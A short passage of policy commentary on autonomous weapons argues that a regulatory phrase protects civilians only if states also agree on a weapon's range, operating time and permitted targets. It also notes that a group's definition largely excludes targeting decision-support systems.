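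That flexibility suits a ship's gun, but for a weapon that searches a town, the phrase will protect civilians only if states also agree on how far the weapon may travel, how long it may operate and what it may attack. The phrase offers even less protection when someone carelessly approves a name on a target list, because the Group's definition mostly leaves out decision-support systems.
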